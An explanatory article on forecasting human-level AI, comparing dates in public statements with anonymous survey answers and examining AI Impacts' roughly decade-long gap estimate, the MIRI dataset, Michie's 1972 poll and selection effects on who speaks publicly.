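# Public statements versus survey answers as sources of AI arrival dates

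## What are public statements and survey answers about AI arrival dates?

In public statements and survey answers, people have predicted when there will be human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts reported that median dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those from public statements by similar people.

Most readers encounter expert opinion about AI in books, talks and news stories. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to appear there, readers will see earlier dates than experts as a whole would give. AI Impacts compared public statements with survey answers partly to estimate the size of that distortion, and described its method as "rough and non-rigorous".

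### Dates, medians and the gap

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, define a timeline prediction as one that gives a date by which to expect an AI whose thinking is comparable to a human's. They distinguish these predictions from claims about what would happen if someone built such a machine, plans for building it, and arguments that nobody can. Sources differ widely in how much a machine must be able to do to count as AI.

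A date on its own says little about confidence. A person's own 50% year is the year by which that person thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to exist. Many survey organizers ask for it directly, along with the years for a 10% and a 90% chance. A median across people is a different quantity: take one date from each person, put the dates in order, and pick the middle one. Suppose five researchers hold these views:

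| Researcher | 10% year | 50% year | Chance of arrival by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2030 | 80% |
| B | 2029 | 2035 | 65% |
| C | 2030 | 2040 | 50% |
| D | 2040 | 2060 | 10% |
| E | 2055 | 2100 | 2% |

The median of the five 50% years is 2040, but only C gives AI an even chance of arriving by then, and the five probabilities for 2040 average 41%. If E's 50% year were 2500, the median would still be 2040. The median of the 10% years is 2030, so "the median date" means little unless you know which question people were answering.

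Some surveys' headline figures are not medians in this sense. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues, collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) fits a probability curve to each person's three pairs, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the five researchers above, this method would give a year after 2040.

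The gap is the median survey date minus the median date in public statements by similar people. It is positive when the survey date is later. For example, if the survey median is 2050 and the statement median is 2040, the gap is ten years. The two groups need to be similar because comparing a survey of computer scientists with statements by novelists would mostly measure a difference between professions.

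### How the two sources work

A public statement is a dated prediction that a person volunteers, or gives to a reporter or interviewer, under their own name. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such statements, includes Elon Musk's remark that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 or, if not, "next year for sure". News stories contain many more. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

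A survey answer is a dated prediction that someone gives, usually anonymously, in reply to a set question put to a group. The literature does not always distinguish survey answers from public statements. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 "public predictions" known by 2018, ranging from single remarks to large surveys.

A person who writes an article about the arrival of AI has usually decided that the subject is worth raising, whereas survey respondents only have to answer when asked. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that answering is the default once someone has opened a questionnaire, and that people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. For the 2023 ESPAI, the organizers emailed researchers at 18,459 working addresses and described the topic only as "the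 future of AI progress", though some recipients could have guessed more because the emails linked to earlier surveys. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. The other 85% may think differently, but AI Impacts argues that 15% is still much larger than the share of people who volunteer a prediction in a prominent place. Most respondents were not enthusiasts for the topic either, as only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when such AI would arrive.

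Publicly predicting a date can also help or hurt the speaker's reputation. A book or an interview gives people who want to be known for a view much more opportunity than a survey does. In the questionnaire for its 2022 survey, AI Impacts (2022) promised that respondents' data would be anonymous in all publications, though the organizers still handled personal data.

Answering a survey also takes little time. Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and they offered $50 or an equivalent reward for completing it. In a pilot, the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate than the group that wasn't, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment brings in people who have no message to spread, whereas few people would write a book about AI timelines without one.

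Public statements and surveys also differ in how they account for people who give no date. A collector of public statements has nothing to enter for them. *Timelines to transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began with a list of well-known people in the field and found that many of them had made no prediction in the last few years. A commenter there added that skeptics less often give numbers. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, noted that in the early days of computing people were willing to say that AI was impossible, but that these claims never reached his graphs because they contained no date. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, a respondent could write "never", and the analysts entered it as 100 million years. People who ignore the survey invitation still leave no date, but the organizers know how many of them there are and can check whether they differ from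 respondents in career or region.

Finally, public speakers often choose the date they discuss, though sometimes an interviewer or a conference theme supplies it. The number attached to the date need not be a 50% chance. In 1950, for instance, Alan Turing predicted a 30% pass rate by 2000 on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The 30% describes how well the machine would do, not how sure Turing was. Survey organizers give each respondent either a year or a probability and ask for the other. In the ESPAI, half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half received years and supplied the probabilities.

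### Interviews

Interviews fall between public statements and survey answers, and the interviewer's method determines which they more closely resemble. A reporter who asks one executive for a date and prints the reply has produced a public statement, even though the executive did not raise the subject. The interviews that Alexander Kruel began in 2011 are harder to place. *Interview series on risks from AI* records that Kruel emailed experts a set list of questions, the first of which asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This resembles a survey, but the experts saw the questions before agreeing to reply, and Kruel asked permission to publish their answers, which then appeared under their names. The experts on his list included Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician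 Timothy Gowers.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers 37 interviewees, 20 of whom answered the question about AI arrival dates with a full set of numbers. AI Impacts lists the series as a survey and also uses its answers as statements.

### The MIRI dataset

Most measurements of public statements about AI arrival dates come from one collection. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, dating from 1950 onward, of which 95 could count as timeline predictions. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong credits Kaj Sotala with analyzing and categorizing the material. Very few of the 95 gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Some gave a range, and others concerned childlike AI or superintelligence,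 so Armstrong reduced each to a single date by hand. He also released a copy without his dates and invited others to make their own estimates.

AI Impacts later edited the collection, and its version had 65 predictions at last count. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the reasons for the cuts. The editors removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some material that the original collectors appeared to have gathered in a biased way. They also removed several results of large surveys that had each been listed as one person's prediction, a change that matters a good deal when comparing statements with surveys. They added a few predictions that the first search had missed, and recoded every entry by the earliest year at which the speaker's words imply that AI is more likely than not, the latest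 year at which they imply that it is less likely than not, or both.

The separation is still incomplete, because the dataset includes 27 people Kruel interviewed by emailing them a list of questions. If later edits kept them all, their replies make up about two-fifths of the 65 entries treated as "public statements".

Armstrong and Sotala wrongly concluded from the collection that experts' and non-experts' dates were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both agreed with her.

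In August 2012, a reader commenting on Armstrong's first post about the data proposed separating the predictions of people who "chose to make a public deal of their views" from those that surveys had collected from less selected groups. The reader reasoned that people are more likely to think AI timelines worth discussing in public if they expect AI soon. Sotala (2013) made a first attempt at comparing the two kinds of prediction in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, using a single poll.

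### Surveys since 1972

Donald Michie conducted that poll in 1972, asking 67 computer scientists working in or close to AI when a machine would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015), it came three decades before any other known survey on the question. So for most of the period in which people were making public predictions, there are almost no survey answers to compare them with.

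AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group has since extended to 2023, lists 20 surveys. The surveys vary in size and in whom they asked. Those from 2009 to 2013 had between about 10 and 72 participants. Several took place at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), where many of those present were trying to build human-level AI or were already thinking about its effects. Other organizers in those years surveyed philosophers of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and some of the field's top researchers. From 2016, organizers mostly surveyed researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences, a much larger group with less of a stake in AGI. The 2023 ESPAI received 1,714 usable answers to its main question about dates. Reported response rates ranged from 10% to 65%.

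The newest survey series is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. It puts new waves of questions to the same panelists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave of April and May 2026, in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely, so a question without that assumption could well have produced a later year.

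### Where a gap could come from

The simplest possibility is that the two sources cover different people. For example, the speakers may be AGI researchers and the respondents machine learning researchers. Even within one profession, people with some views may be more likely than their colleagues to make public predictions (selection into speaking). Shading is when one person gives a different date in public than they would give anonymously.

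The other two possible explanations, recording and question wording, don't require any difference in what people believe or are willing to say. Recording covers every step in turning a person's words into a date in a dataset, including the loss of reverse predictions, which are statements that AI will not have arrived by a given year. Question wording covers how answers change with a survey's definition of human-level AI or the form in which it asks for a date.

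These causes can act together and may push in different directions. AI Impacts did not try to control for most variables in its comparison, so its figure of roughly a decade could reflect any mix of them.

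## How large was the gap in the original comparisons?

The claim that surveys give later dates than public statements is based on two comparisons. In February 2013, Kaj Sotala compared one 1972 poll with the statements in the original MIRI dataset. He found that the poll gave later dates but did not estimate the gap. In 2015, AI Impacts compared six surveys, most of them recent at the time, with statements by people in similar fields and estimated the gap at roughly a decade. That estimate depends heavily on the dates given by six speakers.

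### The 1972 poll

The poll appeared in *Nature*, near the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article on what AI programs could then do. Michie wrote that forecasters of machine intelligence had no objective basis, so for the moment one could only record opinions. He then reported the answers of the 67 British and American computer scientists. He wrote almost nothing about method, and *Michie Survey* (AI Impacts) notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

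Besides arrival dates, the poll asked about industrial uses of AI, its links with brain research and the risk that machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible. Because the poll covered so many topics, views on arrival dates probably had little influence on who took part.

Michie summarized dozens of anonymous dates in his article but gave none of his own, so a collector of public statements would have had no date to enter for him. He thought that primitive but complete "working models" of an intelligent system were not very far off, and treated the further wait for near-human performance as a separate topic.

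He printed the answers as a graph. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, the 2013 post that Stuart Armstrong put up on Sotala's behalf, has the counts:

| Years until human-level AI | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The counts add up to 63, so four of the 67 seem not to have answered this question. The median answer is 50 years, which points to 2022. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, only two of ten surveys since 2005 have a longer median wait, and most have medians of 20 to 40 years.

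### Sotala's comparison

Armstrong and Sotala's earlier graphs sorted public statements into five-year intervals, much narrower than the categories in Michie's poll. Identical sets of opinions could look different when grouped into intervals of different widths, so Sotala moved each statement into the nearest of the poll's five categories. Predictions of less than 7.5 years went into the 5-year category, 7.5 to 15 years into the 10-year category, 15 to 35 into the 20-year category, 35 to 50 into the 50-year category, and anything longer into the category for more than 50 years.

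The arrival dates in the statements still looked clearly earlier than those in the poll. Sotala took this as some support for the view that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than the "self-selected predictions that we keep hearing about", but he described the poll as a single data point. He published the regrouped statements only as a chart, so the post has no figure for the gap in years.

The regrouping depends on how the 1972 respondents read their options. The poll seems to have offered nothing between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected AI in 30 years would have chosen 20 if they picked the nearest option, as Sotala's rule assumes, but 50 if they took the options as upper limits. Grace raised a similar possibility, that a number of people would have said 35 years and rounded up to 50.

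This leaves the poll's median uncertain by a decade or more. If people chose the nearest option, the middle respondent expected to wait at least 35 years. If they treated the options as upper limits, the middle respondent could have expected to wait anywhere from just over 20 years to 50. In that case, some of the difference in Sotala's chart could come from his rule, which rounds a 30-year statement down to 20, while a respondent with the same opinion would have chosen 50.

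AI Impacts objected to the comparison for another reason. Most of the statements came from recent decades, while all of the poll answers came from the early 1970s. In its view, the circumstances of the two groups were too different for the comparison to reveal much about statements and surveys as such. People in 1972 had seen fewer computers and fewer failed predictions than people writing in 2010.

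AI Impacts added, however, that a comparison limited to the same period would probably have shown a larger difference. All six pre-1980 statements in its edited dataset put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for the whole dataset. If each speaker had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is 1.6%. In the poll, only 17 of 63 people (27%) chose 20 years or less.

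Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* reports that some of the earliest AI researchers seem to have thought human-level machines might need only a couple of decades of work. It cites a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. If the people best known for AI held such views while most of their colleagues didn't, public statements from the period would have given earlier dates than a poll would have. But six statements are weak evidence for that conclusion, and some may be much older than the poll.

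Grace found that the original MIRI dataset contained Michie's poll and what appeared to be an accidental duplicate of it under the names of two other researchers, Firschein and Coles. Sotala compared the poll with "the rest of the database", so he presumably excluded Michie's entry, but the duplicate may have stayed in. One entry among 95 would have made little difference to his chart.

Sotala deliberately used no other surveys. In a comment under the post, he said that people who attend AGI conferences are "extremely self-selected", so their answers could not represent mainstream opinion. He thought Alexander Kruel's emailed interviews were somewhat better, since Kruel had also approached well-known people in mainstream AI. But he still considered them unrepresentative, because Kruel had chosen several interviewees for their work on AGI. Two years later, AI Impacts included both kinds of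 source in its comparison.

### How AI Impacts matched surveys with speakers

Without matching, statements and surveys from these years give similar dates. The median minimum probable year (minPY) for statements since 2000 was 2042. A statement's minPY is the earliest year by which it implies that AI is more likely than not. According to AI Impacts, the surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving had medians between 2035 and 2050.

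But many of those surveys took place at AGI conferences, where people tend to expect AI sooner. Dates from a survey of enthusiasts can match those from a mixed group of speakers even if each kind of person gives earlier dates in public than in surveys. AI Impacts therefore sorted the speakers into four groups: AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. It then matched each survey's participants to the group or groups they most resembled, and compared the survey's median with the median minPY of the speakers in those groups.

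The statement medians come from predictions made in 2000 or later by 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. AI Impacts called its categories ambiguous, said it had looked only cursorily at who took the surveys, and offered the result as a "ballpark estimate only".

AI Impacts (2015) published these comparisons:

| Survey | Survey median | Median of matched speakers | Gap in years |
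|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 (other) | +23 |
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 (AI researchers) | +11 |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | +7 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | −2 |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051 (AI researchers) to 2062 (other) | in range |
| FHI | 2050 | 2033 (AGI researchers) to 2062 (other) | in range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030 (futurists) to 2062 (other) | in range |

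The seven rows cover six surveys, because AI Impacts split Kruel's interviewees into two groups. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* covers 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference. Their median year for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test was 2040. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research group at Oxford, surveyed 35 people at a 2011 conference on the effects of AGI. Participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference, answered a short and apparently informal poll.

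Bruce Klein's 2007 survey was by far the largest, with 888 participants. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on several later polls of experts, says Klein was then working at the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later commissioned the MIRI dataset. AI Impacts could say little about his participants except that they were acquaintances of someone enthusiastic about AGI.

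William Bainbridge's respondents had the least to do with AI. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). They estimated dates for many possible inventions, including a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain. Most seem to have come from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, and few worked on AI.

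### What "in range" can hide

When a survey's participants seemed to belong to two groups, AI Impacts used the medians of both groups as the ends of a range and checked whether the survey median fell between them. It did not estimate what share of participants belonged to each group. For the FHI conference, the range runs from 2033 to 2062, a span of 29 years.

A survey can fall inside such a range and still differ greatly from comparable statements. If nearly everyone at the FHI conference resembled the AGI researchers, the right comparison would be 2033, a gap of 17 years. The right comparison would be 2062 if nearly everyone resembled the "other" speakers, which would put the survey 12 years earlier than the statements. The gap for Klein's survey could likewise be anywhere from −12 to +20 years.

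Two of the survey medians are also less exact than they look. Klein's median answer was a range of years, 2030 to 2050, and AI Impacts used the last year. Using the middle year, 2040, would make Klein's median ten years earlier. The 2056 date for AI@50 may be too early, because the median answer was "more than 50 years" and 2056 is only the earliest year the median could be. AI Impacts reports that 41% of respondents chose this option. If the true median was later than 2062, the survey gave a later date than both groups of speakers.

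### The median for six people

AI Impacts did not average its results, but the four numerical gaps average 9.75 years, close to its figure of a decade. The gaps total 39 years, 23 of which come from Bainbridge's survey. The other three average 5.3 years.

The Bainbridge gap depends on a median of 2062 for statements by the six "other" speakers. Elsewhere on the same page, AI Impacts gives the median minPY for "other" speakers since 2000 as 2101. The medians for AGI researchers, AI researchers and futurists are the same in both places. The page does not explain the difference, and both figures remained after an update in December 2020.

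If 2101 is right, Bainbridge's respondents gave a date 16 years *earlier* than comparable speakers, and the average of the four gaps is exactly zero. The three ranges change as well, because each has the "other" median as its upper end:

| Survey | Gap if the "other" median is 2062 | Gap if it is 2101 |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | +11 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | −2 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | +7 | +7 |
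| Bainbridge | +23 | −16 |
| FHI | −12 to +17 | −51 to +17 |
| Klein | −12 to +20 | −51 to +20 |
| AI@50 | −6 to +5 | −45 to +5 |
| Mean of the four single figures | +9.75 | 0 |
| Mean of all seven, using midpoints | +6.4 | −7.5 |

The midpoints assume that each mixed audience was half one group and half the other, which nobody has checked. Still, the last row shows that replacing one statement median changes the average by almost 14 years and reverses its sign.

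The two figures may differ because of changes to the dataset, which AI Impacts warned it kept editing and might no longer match its descriptions. AI Impacts could also have taken 2062 from a different set of "other" speakers, such as one that included the three from before 2000. Or it could have copied the wrong number, since 2062 is also the survey median for Kruel's AI researchers.

People outside AI who make dated predictions disagree widely, so adding or removing one prediction can move their median by decades. Suppose the six dates were 2030, 2045, 2062, 2140, 2200 and 2300 (these are invented numbers). The median would be 2101, halfway between the third and fourth dates. Removing any one of the last three would change it to 2062.

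Even an undisputed median would be weak evidence about such speakers in general. If six people were drawn at random from a large population, the population's true median would lie outside the range of their answers only if all six answers were above it or all six were below it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. So a confidence interval of about 97% for the median spans the full range, from the earliest answer to the latest. AI Impacts' speakers were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

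The medians for the 13 AGI researchers and 16 AI researchers are more reliable. By the same reasoning, an interval with about 98% coverage for the median runs from the third to the eleventh of 13 answers, or from the fourth to the thirteenth of 16. That is narrower than the full span but probably still covers decades, given how much experts disagreed. Chance could easily produce gaps of +7 and −2 years in groups this small.

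### Kruel's interviews on both sides

Kruel's interviewees appear in the table as survey respondents, and most of them also appear among the speakers. AI Impacts acknowledged this, describing the interviews as "somewhere between statements and surveys", but did not calculate how much of the comparison the interviews make up.

AI Impacts sorted the 27 interviewees in the dataset into the same four groups, so their numbers can stand beside those of the speakers since 2000:

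| Group | Speakers since 2000 | Kruel interviewees in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 10 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 13 |
| Futurists | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 27 |

AI Impacts may have dropped a few of the 27 in later edits, or found no minPY in their answers. If it kept all 27, about two-thirds of the "public statements" since 2000 are replies to an emailed list of questions, as are about four-fifths of those from AGI and AI researchers.

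This makes the two Kruel rows very hard to interpret, because they mostly compare people's answers with the same people's answers. If the groups and the coding had been identical, both gaps would have been zero regardless of what people say in public. The 11-year gap for AI researchers must come from the few speakers who were not Kruel's interviewees, from interviewees included on only one side of the comparison, or from differences in how AI Impacts read the same replies.

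The first of these would be a real difference between statements and surveys. Suppose all 13 interviewees count on both sides, and the other three AI researchers gave very early dates in public. Adding those three dates moves the median from the seventh of the original 13 dates to midway between the fifth and sixth. The gap would then be real but diluted. A comparison that left out Kruel's interviewees could have found a larger gap, but it would have had only three AI researchers on the statement side.

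The overlap affects AGI-09 too. Its 21 attendees gave a median of 2040, compared with 2033 for the 13 AGI speakers, but as many as 10 of those speakers were answering Kruel's questionnaire. So the 7-year gap is largely a difference between two questionnaires. Kruel asked about scientific and technical ability, while the 2040 date is for passing the Turing test. AGI-09 attendees disagreed about whether the Turing test would be passed before or after AI could do Nobel-quality science, so there is no obvious way to correct for the difference.

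In the comparisons for Bainbridge's and Klein's surveys, Kruel's interviewees make up at most half of the matched speakers. But both results depend on whether 2062 or 2101 is used, and Klein's is only a range. So no row in the table is independent of Kruel's interviews and also gives a firm number.

### Errors of timing and matching

AI Impacts compared calendar years, but the surveys and statements were not all made at the same time. In the MIRI dataset, the number of years people expect to wait hardly changes with when they make the prediction (correlation 0.13), so later predictions tend to name later years. Kruel began his interviews in 2011, and many of the statements are therefore newer than the surveys by Bainbridge, Klein and the organizers of AI@50 and AGI-09.

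Comparing waiting times instead of arrival dates would make some gaps larger. The median attendee at AGI-09 expected to wait 31 years, from 2009 to 2040. If most AGI speakers made their predictions around 2011, their median of 2033 means a wait of about 22 years, and the gap grows from seven years to nine. This correction is small, but it would raise the estimated gap, unlike the change from 2062 to 2101.

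The way AI Impacts coded statements could also hide part of a gap. Survey organizers usually ask for the year in which AI becomes as likely as not, while someone making a public statement may have been discussing a later year. AI Impacts noted that this could make the dates it assigned to statements too late.

Matching errors can matter more, and even small mistakes about who attended a conference can remove the whole gap. The median AI researcher in the dataset gave a date 18 years later than the median AGI researcher, a difference larger than most of the gaps in the table. AI Impacts matched AGI-09 with AGI researchers, although its own list of surveys describes the participants as coming from both an AGI conference and the AI field. If the attendees had resembled the AI researchers, the statement median would have been 2051 and the gap −11 years. An even mixture would give a gap of roughly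 −2 years.

### From the table to "roughly a decade"

AI Impacts gave several estimates of the gap. On the page with the table, it wrote that the difference seemed to be "on the order of a decade", with around half of the surveys later than expected and the rest about as expected. Its summary page gives both "roughly a decade" and a range of about zero to two decades. Its page on publication biases gives less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate". AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also gives less than a decade for the difference between statements and surveys, and around two decades for the effect of choosing groups that are already optimistic.

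Of these descriptions, "zero to two decades" is closest to the figures in the table, although −2 and +23 fall slightly outside it. "Roughly a decade" fairly describes the average, but only if 2062 is used as the median for "other" speakers. "Less than a decade" is harder to justify, since two of the four numerical results, +11 and +23, are larger than that. It fits better if one gives Bainbridge's survey little weight. That would be reasonable given the survey's size and the doubt about its comparison group, but AI Impacts did not say that it had done so.

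The choice matters because AI Impacts used the gap to estimate the most that early predictions could be over-represented in public. It argued that survey answers should have little of this bias and that survey medians were rarely more than a decade later than similar public statements. It therefore inferred that the selection of who speaks publicly probably makes those statements less than a decade too early. But the table does not give the reliable upper limit on the gap that this inference needs. Including Kruel's interviewees would shrink any real difference, and the ranges for FHI and Klein could include a gap of 17 or 20 years.

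The evidence that surveys gave later dates than public statements is somewhat better than the evidence for any particular size of gap. Three of the four numerical gaps are positive using 2062, and two of the four are positive using 2101. The 1972 poll also supports a gap in this direction, and it does not depend on Kruel's interviews, the "other" speakers or AI Impacts' matching. Its 63 respondents outnumber the pre-2005 predictions in the original MIRI dataset. But the poll comes from a single year, with only a handful of statements for comparison, so it cannot show that a gap of any given size still existed when AI Impacts made its table.

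## Is the gap explained by who speaks in public?

Selection could produce the gap at two points. First, people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to go into AI research, and AGI research in particular. Second, some of them later give a date in public, which most of their colleagues never do. AI Impacts could remove only the first effect by matching survey participants with speakers from similar fields. If the AGI researchers who expect AI soonest are also the most likely to speak, public dates from AGI researchers will still be earlier than those in a survey of the same field.

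If the date people expect affects whether they speak in public, this selection can easily produce a gap of a decade or more, even if everyone is honest. It is much harder to tell whether this happened in AI Impacts' comparison, because few of the recent "statements" in the MIRI dataset came from people who had volunteered a date.

### Selection into a field

In statements since 2000, the median minPY was 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else (2062 in the 2015 table). The groups most involved with human-level AI expected it soonest.

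AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives a reason to expect this order. A person's predicted date depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and view of past technological progress. People who are optimistic about AI before they know much about it are more likely to enter the field, and AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Experts' dates will therefore be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had become equally well informed. AI Impacts applies the argument only to predictions that rest on personal judgment, but it thinks most predictions about AI do.

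This can happen even if everyone is rational. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a forum post on the general problem, describes hypothetical researchers who reason perfectly but have come across different evidence. If a field seems more worth studying to people who already accept its premises, its experts will accept those premises more often than equally capable outsiders. The post's example is philosophy of religion, where 70% of specialists accept or lean toward theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. One commenter objected that perfectly rational people who knew each other to be rational would end up agreeing. The reply was that they would first have to share all their evidence faster than they gained more.

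Expertise could also explain why AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner, since they may know more about how to build it. AI Impacts accepts that it cannot rule this out with its data. It also mentions wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take.

The 2023 ESPAI provides some weak evidence on whether expertise affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If knowing more about AI led people to expect HLMI sooner, senior researchers might have given earlier dates. But each comparison covered only a little over 200 people, divided into four groups, so it could have missed a difference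 of several years. Citations are also an imperfect measure of relevant expertise, since a researcher can have thousands of them for work on image recognition without knowing much about the prospects for human-level AI.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with US adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups were answering a survey, so who chooses to speak in public cannot explain the difference. As with older data, the cause is still ambiguous. People who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join an AI company, but staff may also have learned something there. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

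AI Impacts treats the differences between groups as rough upper limits on the bias. These differences are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. It attributes most of each difference to bias in the smaller group. For example, suppose a tenth of AI researchers move into AGI purely out of optimism, and their dates average 20 years earlier than those of the other nine-tenths. If the average for all AI researchers is unbiased, the AGI researchers' dates are on average 18 years too early and the others' are two years too late.

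Comparing AGI researchers' public statements with AGI researchers' survey answers removes the effect of any difference in optimism or expertise between fields. Explaining the gap therefore doesn't require knowing which of the two separates the fields, but knowing would help a reader decide which field's dates to believe.

People who join a field because they are optimistic distort the overall picture only if their field supplies more than its share of predictions. AI Impacts thinks AGI researchers do supply more than their share, in both public statements and surveys. They made about a third of the statements since 2000. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. So the surveys leaned toward AGI researchers at least as much as the statements did, which could have hidden a gap between the two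 sources until AI Impacts matched the groups.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites AI Impacts for the concern that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But a bias of equal size in surveys and public statements would not change the gap between their medians.

Matching by field is also less effective when the categories are broad. "AI researcher" covers people who build vision systems for factories as well as people who study general reasoning. If the second group expects AI sooner and makes more of the public statements, some of the difference between specialties will remain after matching.

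### How honest speakers can produce a gap

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each with one date in mind. They would give the same date to a reporter as they would in an anonymous survey, but their chance of ever speaking publicly depends on what the date is. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Expected year of human-level AI | Researchers | Share who speak publicly | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
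| 2035 | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| 2050 | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| 2080 | 450 | 4% | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.2% | 92 |

A survey that all the researchers answer has a median of 2050, because the 500th and 501st researchers, ranked by expected date, both expect AI in that year. The median for the 92 who speak in public is 2035, the date that the 46th and 47th speakers both expect. The medians are 15 years apart, although nobody has changed their date for the public and everyone works in the same field. People who expect AI in 2035 make up a quarter of the researchers and 54% of the speakers.

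Only the ratios between the speaking rates affect the median. Halving every rate would leave 46 speakers, and their median would still be 2035. Even if almost nobody in a field speaks, those who do can be representative, provided that the decision to speak doesn't depend on the date a person expects.

However, the size of the gap is sensitive to the speaking rates. The speakers' median is 2035 only if the speakers who expect AI in 2035 outnumber the 42 other speakers, which requires more than 16.8% of the people who expect that date to speak. At 16%, only 40 of them would speak, the median would be 2050, and the gap would disappear. Real dates are more spread out than the three in this example, so the median would move more gradually, but a modest change in who speaks could still move it by years.

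Differences in who speaks can also make the gap negative. If the highest and lowest rates are swapped, 4% of the people who expect AI in 2035 speak, and 20% of those who expect it in 2080 do. The three groups then have 10, 24 and 90 speakers, and the speakers' median date is 2080, 30 years later than the survey's. This could happen when news stories about AI mostly quote skeptics.

### Who has had a reason to speak?

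AI Impacts expected voluntary statements to come disproportionately from people with "exciting things to say or strong agendas", and thought its result was roughly what one would see if people advertised their more surprising views. Speakers may gain from making striking claims, and an early date is usually more exciting than a late one, but an unusually late date can also be surprising. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10% answered "a lot". These people may have the most to gain from publishing a date, but the question doesn't show whether they expected HLMI earlier or later than the typical researcher.

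The early history of AI fits the idea that optimists spoke more. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In Coefficient Giving's 2016 study of past AI forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might come. He suggests that most early AI scientists may have been more skeptical than Minsky but less motivated to write about it.

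Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may be one example. He told a panel in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might require a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later, he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulating the brain's neurons within the next decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Neither remark gives a date for human-level AI, so neither could offset Minsky's date in a median.

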